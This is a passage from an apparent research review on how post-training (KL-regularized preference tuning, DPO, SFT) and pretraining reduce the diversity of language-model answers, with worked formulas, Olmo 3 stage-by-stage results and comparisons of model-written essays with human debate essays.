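The starting probabilities matter too, and tuning can widen the range. If A had started at 1 per cent and B at 99, tuning with β = 0.1 would raise A to 37 per cent and the effective number of readings from 1.06 to 1.93. Below a β of about 0.09, A would become more likely than B, and at 0.01 it would have almost all the probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe β as a knob for choosing between initially rare answers with higher rewards and common answers with lower rewards.

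Their title refers to the target of the training. With a reward gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they call common, the higher-scoring of two answers that started out equally likely becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Even perfect optimization, with unlimited computing power and excellent data, would therefore produce a concentrated model.

### Whether the penalty is to blame

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. So do Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, who show that the distortion persists even when the reward model captures raters' preferences perfectly. But they also show that without any penalty, a 51/49 split among raters would lead the model to give the majority's answer every time. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*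 (2026) instead attributes the concentration to maximizing average reward, and concludes that the penalty only works against it.

The formula supports the second account of where the pressure comes from. Raising β moves the model back towards its starting probabilities, so the penalty preserves variety that reward maximization would remove. It doesn't preserve the raters' proportions, except in special cases such as β = 1 with equal starting probabilities. Every answer that was possible before tuning keeps a probability above zero, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) treats the penalty as a guarantee against collapse for that reason. But at β = 0.01 reading B would appear about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ answers, so no user would ever see it.

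Another explanation is the type of penalty. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the concentration to the "mode-seeking" form of KL divergence, which averages over the tuned model's own answers and can lead the model to settle on one cluster of good answers. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to represent several clusters. They argue that the rewards, the starting probabilities and β matter more in a flexible model. Xiao and colleagues also find that switching to another divergence from the same broad family does not remove the bias.

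### Separating variety from loyalty to the old model

Soft Preference Learning, the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, starts from the fact that the KL penalty does two jobs. With the sign reversed, it splits into

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = H(\pi) + \sum_y \pi(y)\ln \pi_0(y)$$

The entropy H(π) favours spreading probability over many answers. The other term favours answers that the starting model already considered likely. Standard training gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α, which changes the optimum to

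$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

In the example, setting both β and α to 0.1 gives reading A 98.3 per cent of the time, as before. Raising only α to 0.2 lowers A's share to 88.4 per cent, and raising it to 1 lowers the share to 60 per cent, the same as the raters'. If the starting model had given the readings unequal probabilities, A's share at α = 1 would differ slightly from 60 per cent.

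The effect resembles that of raising the temperature, a common setting. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities of the possible next tokens, but it acts on one token at a time, so small errors accumulate and long answers can become incoherent. Soft Preference Learning instead evens out the probabilities of whole answers while keeping their ranking. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, separately with DPO and Soft Preference Learning, then compared 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Across nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO at raised temperatures.

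They also generated 32 responses to each of 60 political statements and had a model score how strongly each response agreed. Doubling α relative to β increased the spread of positions compared with standard DPO. Raising the temperature to 1.4 increased it by a similar amount but made the text less coherent. This suggests that the method can vary a model's stance as well as its wording, though two responses can take the same stance for different reasons.

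The experiments show that developers can recover variety by giving entropy more weight. They are weaker evidence about why the variety was lost, because flattening a model's probabilities would add variety whatever the cause. GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that adding entropy doesn't guarantee variety, because a small entropy weight produces the same exponential gaps as a small β.

Full proportionality may also be undesirable. Slocum and colleagues got the best results from values of α between the standard setting and 1. Raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in the preference data they used for the diversity comparison, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Favouring the majority would filter out such errors, but it would also suppress a defensible reading that only a minority of raters preferred.

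### Equally good answers and the pull of familiar text

Raters may also consider two readings equally good. Their rewards then cancel, and the optimum keeps the readings' original relative odds at every value of β. For example, a reading that starts fifteen times less likely than another stays fifteen times less likely, even if both are very good.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training the small model Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the standard runs, the model ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favoured before training. The optimum doesn't explain the runs that settled on 2, because it never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers. Chance during training may therefore add to the concentration the formula predicts.

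Ties may not stay ties if raters prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and connect it to psychological findings that people like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read. They model the reward as true quality plus w ln π₀(y), where w is the strength of the bias. The optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+w/\beta}\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

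With β = 0.1 and w = 0.1, the exponent on the starting probabilities is 2, so two equally good readings that began at 60/40 would move to 69/31. Raising w to 0.5 would move them to 92/8 instead. In this account, raters only need to prefer more predictable text, not the common reading itself.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct and compared their helpfulness ratings with how predictable the text was under two base models. The estimates of w were 0.57 and 0.65. These figures can't go directly into the formula, because they are based on predictability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality in other ways. A clearly organized answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, and preferring it would not be a bias.

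Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, requires no training. The user asks for five jokes with their probabilities instead of one joke. The researchers argue that asking for a distribution produces something closer to the range the base model learned, rather than just the most typical joke. Consistent with this, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that post-trained models can describe a spread of answers but fail to reproduce it when repeatedly asked for a single answer.

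In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompts. People also rated the difference between pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. Jokes scored 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the prompt asked for several at once, and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling, so most of the gain came from asking for several jokes. For stories, asking for several raised the score only from 2.74 to 2.76, while asking for their probabilities as well raised it to 3.06. A lawyer could ask for five readings of the park rule in the same way, but the main tests covered creative writing, simulated dialogue, lists of facts and mathematics problems, not legal arguments.

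### Raters who disagree

A single reward function also discards information about who prefers what. A 60/40 split gives a reward gap of 0.405 whether every rater leans slightly towards reading A, or six in ten firmly favour A and the rest firmly favour B.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model tuned on a single reward must fall short for some groups when the groups' preferences differ enough, and that the guaranteed shortfall is larger for smaller and more distinctive groups. In the paper's demonstration, most raters wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The tuned model wrote very positive reviews and ignored concision.

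However, the winning reading is not always the majority's favourite. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that standard preference learning combines raters' views by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank the readings A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B wins 70 per cent and C wins 20 per cent, so B gets the highest reward although most raters prefer A. If the three readings start equally likely and raters compare every pair equally often, a model tuned with β = 0.1 gives B about 95 per cent of the time. A model could therefore converge on a reading that few raters dislike.

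### From the formula to real arguments

All of these derivations describe the optimum of training, and developers usually stop before reaching it. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early limits the change but doesn't alter the target. The Bradley–Terry model may also fit raters poorly, and the formula doesn't cover other possible causes of similar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that SFT can increase or decrease diversity, and Yun, An and colleagues suggest in *The Price of Format* (2025) that the format of chat prompts may itself reduce it.

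The effect can be much smaller in practice than in the two-answer example. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, with two standard reinforcement-learning methods and tested it on creative questions. The average number of distinct kinds of answer went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, and both changes were well within the margin of error. Diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while diversity of wording rose. Some other models, measured at successive training stages, lost more diversity.

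In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers written by people, giving more weight to those that other people had voted for. These models were worse at predicting unseen human answers than models trained with equal weights. Favouring unpopular answers or assigning the weights at random had the same effect. Unequal weighting was therefore enough to worsen the fit, even with no model-written text in the data. However, the poorer fit may reflect a shift in the models' answers rather than a loss of variety.

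Preference tuning can concentrate a model's arguments or only its phrasing, depending on what raters reward. The 60/40 example treats each reading as one answer, but a model can write many different briefs for each. Suppose readings A and B start equally likely, and raters care only about organization, so a well-organized brief gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of a well-organized brief by about 22,000. If half the briefs for each reading start out well organized, nearly all will be afterwards, but the readings stay at 50/50. If 20 per cent of the A briefs and 10 per cent of the B briefs start out well organized, A's share rises to about 67 per cent, even though no rater prefers either reading.

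## Tests of models before and after post-training

Tests that compare versions of a model, from the base model to the finished assistant, show large losses of variety in meaning. In most of these tests, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for more of the loss than preference tuning. Some of the narrow answers are already present in the base model.

Early work suggested that preference tuning reduces the variety of models' output. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarize text and found that RLHF produced less varied summaries than SFT, in both wording and meaning. They found no meaningful difference for instruction following, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes. Because they compared RLHF with SFT, their result does not show how much variety SFT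 had already removed. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) then reported in *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* that alignment reduced the variety of models' concepts, for example in the colours they associated with words.

### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras traced the loss stage by stage in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They tested the base version of the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters, and twelve versions that its developers had trained from it along three lines:

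- The Think line (three versions) went through SFT on step-by-step reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- The Instruct line (three versions) started from Think's SFT version. It had a second round of SFT, on about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of models and without the reasoning, then DPO and reinforcement learning.
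- The RL-Zero line (six versions) skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

Each version answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, which ranged from summarizing news and writing code to discussing contested values. Most tasks had about 500 prompts. The researchers deleted the reasoning and compared the final answers, mainly by the mean distance between their embeddings. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance. The contested-values rows come from PRISM, a collection of prompts on which people's values differ.

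| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct, 15 tasks | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, 15 tasks | none | none | −7 | 93 |
| Think, contested values | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 |
| Instruct, contested values | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |

The Think and Instruct lines end almost equally narrow, but they lose variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the SFT data. A model that learns to imitate two closely related teachers will have little more variety than they do, which leaves little for DPO to remove.

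The comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the Instruct line inherited the Think line's first round of SFT and its data also differed in other ways. The Instruct line's second round of SFT raised average variety from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level, so SFT can restore variety as well as remove it.

On the contested questions, the Vendi Score for 16 answers fell from 4.6 to 1.6. Only one other task, a news-summary test, had a larger drop in both lines. But the variety of wording on these questions, measured by a length-corrected count of distinct word sequences, roughly tripled, from 0.24 to 0.74 in the Think line and 0.70 in the Instruct line.

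Two details of the set-up could have produced the result artificially, but neither explains much of it. The researchers ran all versions at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's variety by about 11 per cent, which makes the later losses look slightly smaller. The researchers also switched off the Think models' reasoning to check whether reasoning first was making the answers similar. On the contested questions, the distance between answers rose only from 0.091 to 0.102. They conclude that the loss is in the model's weights and that users cannot undo it by changing the format. Their summarization results fit that conclusion less well, since the distance on one task doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, but the summaries also became much worse.

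### Removing wrong answers and losing right ones

Post-training reduces variety partly by removing a base model's mistakes. To find out how much of the reduction this explains, Karouzos and colleagues compared the distance among all 16 answers with the distance among the correct ones on six tasks with checkable answers. If the distance among all answers falls only because post-training removes errors, the distance among correct answers should not change.

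Three of the tasks show how much the result can differ. The last column, calculated from the published distances for the final Instruct model, gives the fall among correct answers as a share of the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |
| School mathematics | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
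| Following format instructions | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |

In the programming task, most of the base model's programs failed, so removing failures explains nearly all of the narrowing. In the format task, an answer is correct if it follows an instruction such as a word limit, whatever else it contains. More than half of the base model's answers broke their instruction, but the rest are almost as varied as the full set, so nearly all the narrowing remains after removing failures. The format task is the closest of the three to writing a legal memo, because many different texts can be acceptable in both.

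Contested questions have no answer key, so nobody can divide the 78 per cent loss on PRISM into error and real loss. Some of it is probably an improvement. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the final versions' answers to the base model's in 91 to 94 per cent of comparisons, which suggests that much of the base model's variety was rambling or irrelevant text. But picking the better of two answers doesn't show whether the worse one contained a defensible view that the final model no longer gives. A professional would have to check which of the base model's defensible views remain. On the checkable tasks, the equivalent check found anything from almost all error to almost all real loss, depending on the task, so the PRISM figure alone doesn't show how many good arguments were lost.

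Asking a model the same question twice is also less useful when its answers vary little. On school mathematics, a single answer from the base model was right 56 per cent of the time, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised this to 80 per cent. The same method raised the Think model's accuracy only from 93.0 to 93.4 per cent, partly because it had few errors left to correct and partly because its answers were so alike. In every version tested, the most common answer was right less often than a single answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A lawyer who asks the same model for a second opinion may get the same answer with the same mistake.

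### Counting only usable answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that researchers should count variety only among answers that are good enough to use. By that measure, preference-tuned models produce more variety than models without preference tuning.

Their main test used 108 programming tasks that specify a program's input but leave open what the program should do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs on all the tests. The basic score is

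$$\text{effective diversity} = \frac{\text{number of distinct valid programs}}{\text{number of programs written}}$$

The researchers also used a version based on pairs of programs. Preference-tuned models from the Llama and Tülu families scored higher than their base models and higher than versions with SFT alone. Among valid programs alone, however, the preference-tuned models' output was more repetitive than that of the SFT versions. Their overall scores were higher because many more of their programs were valid.

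Whether this settles the question for professionals depends on how many drafts they read. Suppose a base model writes 32 memos on the ambulance, of which 8 are usable and defend five readings between them. A tuned model also writes 32, of which 30 are usable and defend six readings. The tuned model scores higher, 6/32 to 5/32. But the base model found five readings in only eight usable memos, and it might overtake the tuned model if somebody sorted through 200 drafts. The tuned model would be better for a lawyer who reads two drafts, but it might not be for an institution that wants every defensible reading.

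The second test used 100 creative-writing prompts, where validity is a matter of degree. A model judge rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs, and the score for a pair was

$$\text{quality}_1 \times \text{quality}_2 \times (1 - \text{similarity})$$

Preference-tuned models were much less diverse than SFT or base models when the score left out the quality terms, but more diverse when it included them. The formula lets higher quality offset greater similarity. Two mediocre stories with quality 0.5 and similarity 0.2 score 0.20, while two good ones with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.6 score 0.32. That may be acceptable for stories, but it isn't for interpretations of a statute, because a better-written brief for the usual reading doesn't replace a missing brief for a different one. A pass mark set by a professional, as in the programming test, would suit legal arguments better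 than a sliding scale.

### Whether a model can still defend another view

A narrow default matters less if the user can override it. A lawyer who wants the bloggers' reading of the park rule can tell the model to defend it, but the tests so far don't show whether the model would comply. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) examines both what it calls default collapse, where a model's unprompted answers concentrate on one perspective, and steerability loss, where instructions to adopt another perspective stop working.

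The researchers' questions describe an everyday decision with two reasonable options, each expressing one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. For each end of each of the six dimensions, they trained a copy of a model to prefer that end, which gave twelve runs per model. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They excluded all questions about work and family from training to test whether the effect spread to new topics.

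Default collapse came quickly. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the held-out questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability declined more slowly, but it did so under all three methods. In DPO and RLHF, it declined more when the penalty for leaving the starting model was weaker. Eventually, models picked the trained option whichever side the instructions named. Both effects also appeared on held-out topics and in answers the models wrote in their own words, although some versions that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it in prose.

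The models mostly seemed unable to comply rather than unwilling. When the researchers asked only which of two answers expressed a given perspective, the trained models failed on most of the questions where steering also failed. The researchers then trained the final Llama models on this recognition task alone. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90 per cent, and the models largely kept their trained default. Dierking and colleagues point out that part of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the two tasks. Even so, the result suggests that a developer could keep a single default without giving up the model's ability to argue the alternatives.

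The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, whereas ordinary post-training mixes many aims. It therefore shows what one-sided training can do, but doesn't measure how steerable current assistants are. Following this experiment's approach, institutions can test more than what a model says about the ambulance by default. They can also ask it to defend each known reading and check whether the resulting memo does so.

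Dierking and colleagues also propose a training objective in which the developer sets a target share for each perspective. At the optimum, the odds between two perspectives are a weighted geometric mean of the odds under ordinary RLHF and the target odds. For example, if RLHF would give reading A 98.3 per cent of the time and the target is 60 per cent, weighting the two equally gives reading A about 90 per cent of the time. In two preliminary settings, the method moved a model's stances closer to the target on one dimension while still training it to favour one side on another dimension.

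### Narrow answers inside the base model

The tests described so far compare finished answers. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead measured how many ways a model could continue at each step. Their branching factor is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where H is the entropy of the model's possible outputs and N is their length in tokens. It gives the effective number of plausible next tokens. Post-training typically divided it by between two and five, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2.

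The branching factor does not count arguments. Even at 1.2, a 100-token answer has effectively 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 80 million, possible versions, and all of them might defend the same reading. The measure does show that the options are already few at the first words, before the model has stated any reason.

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mostly teaches a model to begin with stock phrases, such as "Sure", after which even the base model would produce a narrow range of text. To test this, they used a large base model, Llama-3-70B, to write most of each answer, and a smaller post-trained model to supply the next word whenever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of the supplied words came early, and the branching factor dropped quickly afterwards, although the base model had not changed.

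In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trace the similarity of models' answers to pretraining. They first gave the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind* to the SFT, DPO and final versions of four Olmo and Tülu models. After SFT, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only slightly. Nearly the same requests produced the most uniform answers after SFT and in the final versions.

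The researchers then tried to change which metaphors a model converges on. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about a thousand general examples plus 30 metaphors in the form "[topic] is a...", none of them about the five topics they later tested. The model still converged on particular metaphors for most of the topics, which it must have learned in pretraining. Adding one example of the most common metaphor for a topic raised that metaphor's frequency to between 48 and 92 per cent. Adding one example of an unlikely metaphor, such as "Time is a sandwich", had no effect, though five to seven copies of an unlikely metaphor about time were eventually enough to change the model's output.

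Finally, the researchers prompted three base models directly. The continuations varied when the prompt was only the start of a metaphor about time. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it, Llama compared time to a river in 87 per cent of its answers, and Olmo 3 compared it to a thief in 85 per cent. The effect was weaker for nostalgia and hope, where no image appeared in more than 34 per cent of any model's answers.

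This is good evidence that a base model can have a narrow set of answers before any post-training, but weaker evidence that post-training adds nothing. The same base models gave varied answers to the plainer prompt, so they contained both the wide and the narrow range, and post-training makes the narrow one the default. The dominant image also changed between some stages. Post-training may also influence pretraining, since base models learn from recent text that can include chatbot answers. Fortier and colleagues suggest that such text may explain why one of their base models, Qwen3, needed less prompting to converge. The experiments on base models also cover only five metaphors, and a preference for rivers is little evidence of how a model chooses between two readings of a statute.

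### When fine-tuning restores the human range

Skobelev, Fithian and Han dispute that fine-tuning inherently narrows a model's range of answers. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, they compare a model with the people it is supposed to imitate by measuring each one's collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. The ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one is 1 when the model is as varied as people are, and 2 when it offers half as many effective choices.

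Researchers gave four small Gemma and Qwen models questions from three large opinion surveys, along with the respondent's demographic group. Three of the models started out too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The researchers then trained all four on real respondents' answers. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, the typical ratio was within 10 per cent of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on less data could make the ratio worse, and one model's rose from near 1 to 2.2 before recovering. In a second test, on programs written by people, the two Qwen models started out more varied than the human programmers and the two Gemma models less varied. Training on human solutions moved both pairs toward the human level.

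A short proof explains why. The gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human answers to the model's:

$$|C_{\text{human}} - C_{\text{model}}| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{model})}$$

For example, if training reduces the divergence to 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. SFT reduces this divergence, so with enough data a model should reproduce whatever variety the examples contain. A model can match the amount of variety without matching its content, since a 60/40 split has the same collision probability as a 40/60 split, but the content also converges as the divergence approaches zero.

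The study used models that had already been post-trained, so it compares them with people rather than with their base versions. Its result is still consistent with what happened in Olmo 3. SFT on the work of two teacher models left little variety, SFT on a broader set of sources restored some, and SFT on thousands of different people's answers came close to the human level. For arguments, however, there is no dataset in which thousands of lawyers each interpret the same clause.

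### How much preference tuning accounts for

In stage-by-stage measurements, preference tuning accounts for anywhere from a small fraction of the loss to more than half. In Olmo 3, DPO caused about 6 per cent of the combined SFT and DPO loss in the Think line and 38 per cent in the Instruct line. On the contested questions, its share was 4 and 14 per cent respectively.

Branching factor results also vary widely. Yang and colleagues measured the factor on story writing with OLMo 2, an earlier model family. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SFT cut it by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO cut it more than SFT did, by 25.6 per cent compared with 14.9 per cent. In a separate set of models from another group, SFT lowered the factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and RLHF each lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17. Repeating DPO on the model's own fresh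 answers kept some of the variety that ordinary DPO removed.

These shares depend on the order of training, because a later stage can only remove what an earlier one has left. On the contested questions, DPO removed 11 per cent of the base model's variety from the Instruct line, but that was about a third of what SFT had left. If DPO had come first, it might have removed much more. None of the 13 versions of Olmo 3 went from the base model straight to DPO, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. The RL-Zero versions skipped SFT and kept 95 per cent of the variety on contested questions. However, their rewards came from mathematics, code and similar tasks rather than from anyone's preferences about contested answers, so their result doesn't rule out a large effect from preference tuning.

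The Olmo 3 figures are also a weak test of the theory that preference tuning turns a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers, because some of the preference pairs came from a GPT model's judgments rather than from people who disagreed. Dierking and colleagues confirmed in experiments that DPO and RLHF can concentrate a model's views when the preferences all favor one side, but SFT on one-sided examples did the same.

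In small open models, whose training stages researchers can study separately, preference tuning narrows the range of answers, but the choice of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data matters more in most comparisons. Pretraining appears to determine many of the answers that models converge on, though nobody has measured its share of the narrowing. A developer who collected more varied preferences but kept the same SFT data would probably recover only part of the lost range.

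## Model-written arguments compared with those of human writers and analysts

On public questions, language models defend a much narrower range of main arguments than invited human essayists do. In data analysis, though, some models vary their methods about as much as research teams do. Only a comparison with people can show whether arguments are missing, because a post-trained model can be less varied than its base model and still be as varied as the people who would otherwise do the writing.

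### Essays on the same public question

Kim and colleagues took human essays from two archives. Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ended in 2018, asked several invited writers the same question, and their essays had a median length of 352 words. The magazine Boston Review runs forums in which commissioned writers reply to a lead essay, typically in about 1,150 words. The researchers excluded questions whose answers change quickly and used 195 Times debates with 1,039 essays and 61 forums with 448 replies.

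Five models then answered the same questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. They wrote 23,381 essays in three conditions:

- **Plain:** the model received only the question and wrote several essays, each in a separate call.
- **Variety:** the model wrote a whole set of essays in one response, with instructions to vary the claims, reasons and structure as widely as possible.
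- **Guided:** the model received one human writer's main argument, tone and anonymized biography, and wrote from that person's perspective.

For the plain condition, the researchers picked each model's most typical main argument and compared the five picks with the human writers' arguments. In the Times debates, 65.3 per cent of the human main arguments were unique, against 3.4 per cent of the models'. In the longer Boston Review essays, the figures were 78.6 and 18.4 per cent, and the human rate was higher in 58 of the 61 forums.

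In the Times debates, 77 per cent of the models' main arguments matched at least one human argument. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4 per cent of the models' plain essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1 per cent of the human essays.

### The cleanliness debate

Nine people wrote for one Times debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. The table shows some of the main arguments and how many writers or models made each one.

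| Main argument | People (of 9) | Models, plain (of 5) | Models, variety (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the hygiene that prevents disease, but drop the anxious pursuit of sterility | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Promote and enforce hand washing, because it saves lives | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Nineteenth-century social change began the obsession, and advertising sustains it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Standards of hygiene differ between cultures | 1 | 0 | 1 |
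| Rigid control of suburban life is futile, and peace comes from accepting mess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Religious purification is a search for the sacred, not just a neurosis | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Extreme cleanliness isolates people from one another | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Americans' hygiene is dangerously inconsistent between private and public places | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By default, all five models defended the same compromise, a sensible position that two of the nine people shared. When the researchers asked for variety, four models also produced the arguments about hand washing and advertising. The arguments about culture, suburban life and religion, which are furthest from the practical question of how much to wash, each came from only one model.

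Models can also converge on arguments that no human writer made. In a debate about Silicon Valley's influence on Washington, all five arguments written without a request for variety began with "While" and weighed better public services against threats to democracy. When asked for variety, all five models also argued that technology workers moving into government was a necessary corrective, which none of the human writers had argued.

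Across the Times debates, a typical model asked for variety recovered about half of the distinct human main arguments, from 50 per cent for Claude to 55 per cent for Gemini. Some models produced varied arguments but still missed many of the human ones. Of Gemini's main arguments, 82 per cent were unique within its own set, compared with 62 per cent for all human writers in each debate and 45 per cent for GPT. Depending on the model, only 48 to 60 per cent of the model's arguments matched any human argument. Kim and colleagues measured variety, not quality, so the rest may include good new arguments as well as weak ones.

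### Different reasons for the same claim

To see how differently writers support the same main argument, Kim and colleagues compared sub-arguments in 16 Times debates where at least three people and all five models had defended the same one. Asking for variety raised the models' unique rate in these debates from 9.1 to 22.9 per cent, still well below the 41.0 per cent for people. In a similar comparison of 16 Boston Review forums, using the plain essays, the rates were 42.2 per cent for people and 16.3 per cent for models.

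Giving a model a human writer's perspective helped only partly. When all five models wrote as the same person, 6.8 per cent of their sub-arguments were unique. When one model wrote as several different people, the figure was 18.4 per cent on average, still less than half the human rate.

The human writers used specific cases and remedies more often than the models did. One cited Hurricane Sandy as evidence of poor flood protection, and another said companies could prevent breaches with complex passwords and frequent software updates. On cybersecurity, MiniMax wrote more generally that failures create "significant externalities" for the public. General reasons like this can support several positions. In 26 two-sided debates, models' essays on opposite sides shared 12.7 per cent of their sub-arguments, compared with 6.5 per cent for human essays.

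### How much the human baseline can support

An editor who commissions a debate has a reason to avoid two essays that make the same point, so the 65.3 per cent figure for invited essayists probably overstates how often people's arguments differ when nobody has selected the writers. Ten lawyers in one office who had the same training and work from the same precedents might repeat one another far more.

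The main comparison also leaves out variation within each model, because it uses only each model's most typical argument. Suppose each of the five models makes the same argument 40 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally among the same three others. All five typical arguments would be identical, so the unique rate would be 0. Drawing one essay at random from each model would instead make about 30 per cent of the arguments unique on average. The 3.4 per cent figure therefore measures how similar the models' most typical arguments are and does not show how similar five users' drafts would be.

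Recovering half of the human arguments is also hard to judge without knowing how many a second group of people would recover. The human unique rate implies that only about 35 per cent of the writers' arguments had a match among those of up to four other writers in the same debate. On that rough comparison, a model asked for variety reproduced more of a panel's arguments than the panel's members reproduced of one another's. A recovery rate of one half therefore need not mean that the models performed poorly. The comparison doesn't show that models are better than people, because the two figures count arguments slightly differently and the editors' selection lowers the human one.

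The models may also have seen the debates during training, so Kim and colleagues checked the six newest Boston Review forums, published between May 2025 and February 2026, and found the same pattern. In these forums, 84.0 per cent of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 per cent of the models', and models asked for variety recovered 53.8 per cent of the human arguments. All six forums appeared after Gemini's training data ended, but only one was clearly too recent for GPT and only one for Claude. DeepSeek and MiniMax do not disclose their cutoffs. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the check covers very few forums.

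The researchers warn that the results may not transfer to legal reasoning or research writing. There is strong evidence that leading models share default positions on public questions, but it doesn't give a rate that applies to briefs.

### Whether evaluators favour common arguments

If reward models give common arguments higher scores, preference tuning could help explain the convergence. Kim and colleagues tested two reward models trained on human preferences, using 102 debates that contained both shared and unique main arguments. Skywork-Reward-V2 favoured essays with shared arguments in 74.7 per cent of debates when people wrote the essays and in 72.3 per cent when language models did. For ArmoRM, the figures were 67.0 and 66.3 per cent. Four other automatic evaluators also favoured shared arguments, although one of their results was not statistically significant. When a person and a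 language model defended equivalent main arguments, both reward models favoured the language model's essays in all 140 debates tested.

Common arguments may be better on average. An evaluator that scored argument quality also gave them higher scores, in 62.0 per cent of debates for human essays and 63.7 per cent for model-written ones. The two reward models are also public and may differ from those used to train the five assistants. But the result fits the theory of how preference tuning reduces variety.

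Human raters often disagree about open-ended answers. *Artificial Hivemind* collected 25 ratings for each of 750 such answers, and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs. Reward models' scores correlated less strongly with the average human judgment when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed. Some of that drop is expected, because correlations weaken when the scores cover a narrower range. Still, a reward model that arbitrarily scores one of two equally good answers higher would push training towards that answer.

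### Similarity across developers

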